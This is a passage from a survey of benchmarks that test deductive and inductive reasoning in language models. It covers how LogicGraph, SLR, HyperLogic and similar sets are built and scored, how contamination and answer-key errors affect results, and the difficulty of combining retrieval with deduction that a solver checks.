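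Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicGraph*, ask for proofs, and for as many different ones as the model can find. In their example, Emma can enter a vault by PIN, by fingerprint or with a security escort. Each route is a set S of premises that proves the goal G, with no premise to spare:

S proves G, and no smaller part of S proves G

They build a question backwards from its conclusion:

1. Choose a conclusion and a rule of inference that could produce it, then add the premises the rule needs.
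2. Treat some of those premises as conclusions and repeat, which lengthens the proof.
3. Return to a conclusion partway along and add a second way to reach it. New premises get new names, so that no unplanned proof appears.
4. Have a language model turn the formulas into a story.
5. Have Prover9, a theorem-proving program, check every step and confirm that the premises don't contradict each other.

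The 900 questions have between 2 and 19 proofs each, with an average depth of about six. To score a model's proof, a language model translates the written steps into formulas, and Prover9 checks them. This procedure agreed with human experts on 95.2% of proofs.

| Model | Found at least one valid proof | Share of all proofs found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.2% | 45.8% |
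| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | 61.7% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.6% | 6.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that models settle on one route early and fail to explore others. A model might also stop because listing eight or more proofs is tedious, although the prompt asked for as many as possible. Gemini 3 Pro found at least one proof for 93.0% of questions with two to four proofs and 97.3% of questions with eight or more, but the share of all proofs it found fell from 70.0% to 48.5%. Extra rules can make a question easier when one proof is enough, so a builder who adds rules has to check that they don't allow a second proof.

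*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) requires models to infer a rule rather than a conclusion. A model sees descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that tells them apart, such as "a train heads east if it has a long car". A program runs the rule on the examples and accepts it only if it classifies every train correctly. The 20 difficulty levels differ in the number of trains, the length of the hidden rule and the vocabulary. Because the task is induction, from examples to a rule, a high score is not direct evidence that a model can apply a given rule.

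On the hardest five levels, GPT-5 solved 46% of the tasks, o3 45% and GPT-4o none. Helff and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the logic rather than the syntax of the rules. That looks doubtful for o3, which solved about 77.5% of tasks over all levels even though only 80% of its rules were valid programs. If both figures cover the same tasks, nearly every rule that ran was correct. GPT-5's results fit the conclusion better, since 98% of its rules were valid programs but it solved about 77% of tasks. GPT-5 and o3 date from 2025, so current models may do better.

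### Objections to generated puzzles

Text generated from formulas is easy to translate back into logic, because a sentence such as "If someone is young and round then they are kind" corresponds to one formula. Es-sebbani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by about 25 points when a language model rewrote each condition as a short paragraph in a detective, spy or heist story. The rewriting did not change the logic, and a separate check confirmed most of the paragraphs. A high score on template sentences therefore overstates how well a model would apply rules written by and for people.

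Models may also have learned the puzzle in training. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turned 25 well-known puzzles into 149 altered versions with different answers. In one original, a dog crosses a river without a bridge and stays dry because the river is frozen. An altered version is set on a hot, rainy day, adds that not a single fur got wet, and then asks whether a frozen river or a bald dog is more likely. The leading models were nearly perfect on the originals, but on the altered versions o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

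Failed deduction doesn't explain all of that loss, since an answer like the bald dog depends on reading the wording as a joke. The tests also used models released between October 2024 and May 2025. The danger of remembered answers is specific to benchmarks that use famous puzzles or a fixed, public set of questions. Generators such as those behind SLR and LogicGraph can avoid it by producing new questions for each test, though a model may still recognise the type of puzzle.

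The older sets have also become too easy. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 200 questions from each of seven benchmarks. All three scored between 98.5% and 100% on ZebraLogic. On five of the seven sets, the best and worst models were at most three points apart.

One of those five is FOLIO, where people wrote the premises in ordinary language and added the logic afterwards. The three models scored between 84.5% and 86%, but errors in the dataset make it unclear whether those scores show a limit on their reasoning. *HyperLogic* cites an audit that found 42.5% of FOLIO's logical translations incorrect, and correcting the labels changed measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Writing the problem first avoids the ready-made translation but makes the answer key less reliable.

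### Writing the problem first

HyperLogic tries to keep the natural wording and still get a dependable answer key:

1. Undergraduates who had taken logic courses wrote 228 short problems in Chinese, on subjects such as travel planning and course selection.
2. Language-model agents rewrote the problems to make them harder, adding branches, misleading premises and sub-questions. They did not work out the answers.
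3. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each translated the finished problem into a formal model, and solvers computed the answers.
4. Automatic checks looked for rules that a translation had missed or invented. One check removes a constraint and asks whether the text permits the situations that this lets in.
5. A human expert resolved the discrepancies. A problem stayed in only if both corrected translations gave the same answers.

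The Base set has 195 problems with 922 sub-questions. The Hard set has 100 problems with one question each and far more possible situations. The builders linked these situations so that a solver can't split a problem into independent parts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the seven models. On Hard, models answered directly, then with a sandbox for writing and running code, and then with a sandbox that also had the software library used to make the answer key.

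| Model | Base, whole problems | Base, single sub-questions | Hard, no tools | Hard, sandbox | Hard, sandbox and library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77.6 | 92.6 | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.2 | 88.9 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.9 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 52.5 | 82.9 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.8 | 81.2 | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
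| GLM-5.3 | 45.6 | 67.2 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |

A whole problem counts as correct only if every sub-question is right, which lowers the scores in the first column and widens the gaps between models. Some of GLM-5.3's deficit is unrelated to logic, because in 99 of its 585 runs on Base it reached its output limit without giving a readable answer.

The models mostly failed to keep track of possibilities. A language model classified 50% to 64% of each model's errors on Base as missing a valid case or including an invalid one, and 12% to 26% as misreading rules. For most models, errors on Base became more common when the correct answer was a longer list or a larger count, but the two leading models made fewer errors on these. On Hard, however, GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 92.6% on single sub-questions to 13.7%. The Hard problems are also more than twice as long, so the number of possible situations may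 not explain the whole drop.

The answer key may favour GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which took the first two places on Base, because they wrote the translations behind it. The expert looked for misreadings that the two shared, but any the expert missed would raise their scores. Excluding ambiguous problems on which their translations disagreed would also tilt the benchmark toward problems that both models read the same way. They may well be the strongest models anyway, but confirming the size of their lead would require an answer key from other translators.

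### When a program does the inference

An agent that can run code can translate a puzzle's rules into a program that searches for the answer, instead of reasoning through the puzzle itself. The sandbox raised every model's score on Hard by 16.7 to 40.1 points. Most models wrote ordinary Python programs that listed the possible situations and filtered them. Only GPT-5.6 Sol used a ready-made solver in about half of its attempts.

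When models can use tools, the score mainly measures whether they can state the problem correctly in code. The solver works out an exact answer from the rules it is given, so its answer is wrong if the model has misread a rule and thereby changed the problem. This may explain why the library helped five models and hurt two, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, which lost six points. To use the library, agents had to choose suitable operations and write the rules in an unfamiliar notation.

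Whether passing a calculation to a program counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is for. A town that wants correct decisions about travel passes should welcome software that does this, but a researcher testing whether a language model can carry out a ten-step proof has to withhold the tools. Rankings should separate scores obtained with tools from those obtained without them.

### Rules spread across documents

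All the deduction benchmarks above hand the system its premises. To combine deduction with question answering over sources, a builder can split the museum's rules and facts across documents, as in the travel-pass example:

- The handbook contains rules A, B and C.
- Mira's staff file contains facts 1, 2 and 3.
- A memo lists the grounds for suspension, one of which is an overdue loan.
- The loan register shows that Mira has an overdue loan.

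A solver that has all four documents concludes that Mira is suspended and does not open the museum. A builder can then remove each document in turn, run the solver again under the closed-world assumption, and see whether the answer changes:

| Missing document | Does Mira open the museum? | What would allow her to open it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Returning her overdue loan |
| Memo | Yes | Nothing needed |
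| Loan register | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Handbook | No | Can't tell |
| Staff file | No | Can't tell |

The yes/no question is flawed because a system that missed the handbook would still get it right. Without the handbook, the solver can't prove that Mira opens the museum, so it returns "no", which happens to be correct. The memo doesn't have this problem, since without it the other documents prove the wrong answer, just as the travel-pass documents do without the circular.

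The question in the last column is better because its answer changes whenever a document is missing. It resembles a task Tafjord and colleagues gave ProofWriter, which had to find a missing fact that would make an unprovable statement provable. The memo needs to list several grounds for suspension, because otherwise a system could guess the loan from the memo alone.

LogicGraph's definition of a proof in which every premise is necessary would not catch the problem with the memo, because it assumes that extra premises can only add conclusions. When rules have exceptions, a smaller set of documents can prove the opposite of what the full set proves, so a benchmark builder has to compare the answers from the two sets rather than check whether a proof still exists.

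Finding the right rule is difficult too. A search for Mira would turn up the staff file and the loan register, but neither mentions suspension, and the memo doesn't mention Mira. *SymbolLKG* (Fan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system that turns a text into a graph, where rules and constraints are separate items linked to the people and things they apply to. When a search finds a person, the system also collects the rules within a few links of that person. A language model then discards the irrelevant rules and translates the rest into code for a solver.

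Fan and colleagues tested the system on five logic benchmarks, where it averaged 78.7%. Logic-LM, an earlier system that also uses solvers, averaged 74.5% but did better on FOLIO and ProofWriter. Fan and colleagues tested retrieval separately on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. Neither group of benchmarks requires a system to search for a rule and then apply it to a case from another document, so good results on both would not show that a system can do this.

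Few benchmarks seem to combine search with deduction that a solver checks. PhantomWiki comes closest, because a logic program computes its answers from facts spread over many invented articles. But its rules are family relations that every reader knows, so the system never has to find a rule or an exception in an article. The questions about trades that break a legal limit require finding a rule, but experts and a language model grade the answers instead of a solver.

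Several things make the combination hard to build:

- **Completeness.** A solver's "not suspended" is correct only if the collection contains every ground for suspension. On the open web, a builder can't guarantee that no other page adds an exception, so the collection has to be closed.
- **Size.** A model with a long enough input can read a small closed collection whole, and the search disappears. A large one needs thousands of documents that look relevant but contain nothing that changes the answer, and every added document is another chance to change it by accident.
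- **Translation.** Someone has to turn the documents into formal rules without error. FOLIO's audit found many mistakes in translations of short texts, and HyperLogic needed two independent translations and an expert for each of its problems.
- **Diagnosis.** Supplying all the documents helps to separate failures of search from the rest, but telling a misread rule from a faulty deduction would take a further test, with the rules already in formal notation.

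Extending PhantomWiki's method could meet the first two requirements. Its program already invents people and writes their articles. It could also invent their institutions, with rules, exceptions and amendments in separate documents, and compute the answers from the same formulas. The translation would be ready-made, as in RuleTaker, unless people or models then rewrote the documents. Each rewritten document would need checking against its formula, as Es-sebbani and colleagues did for their detective stories.
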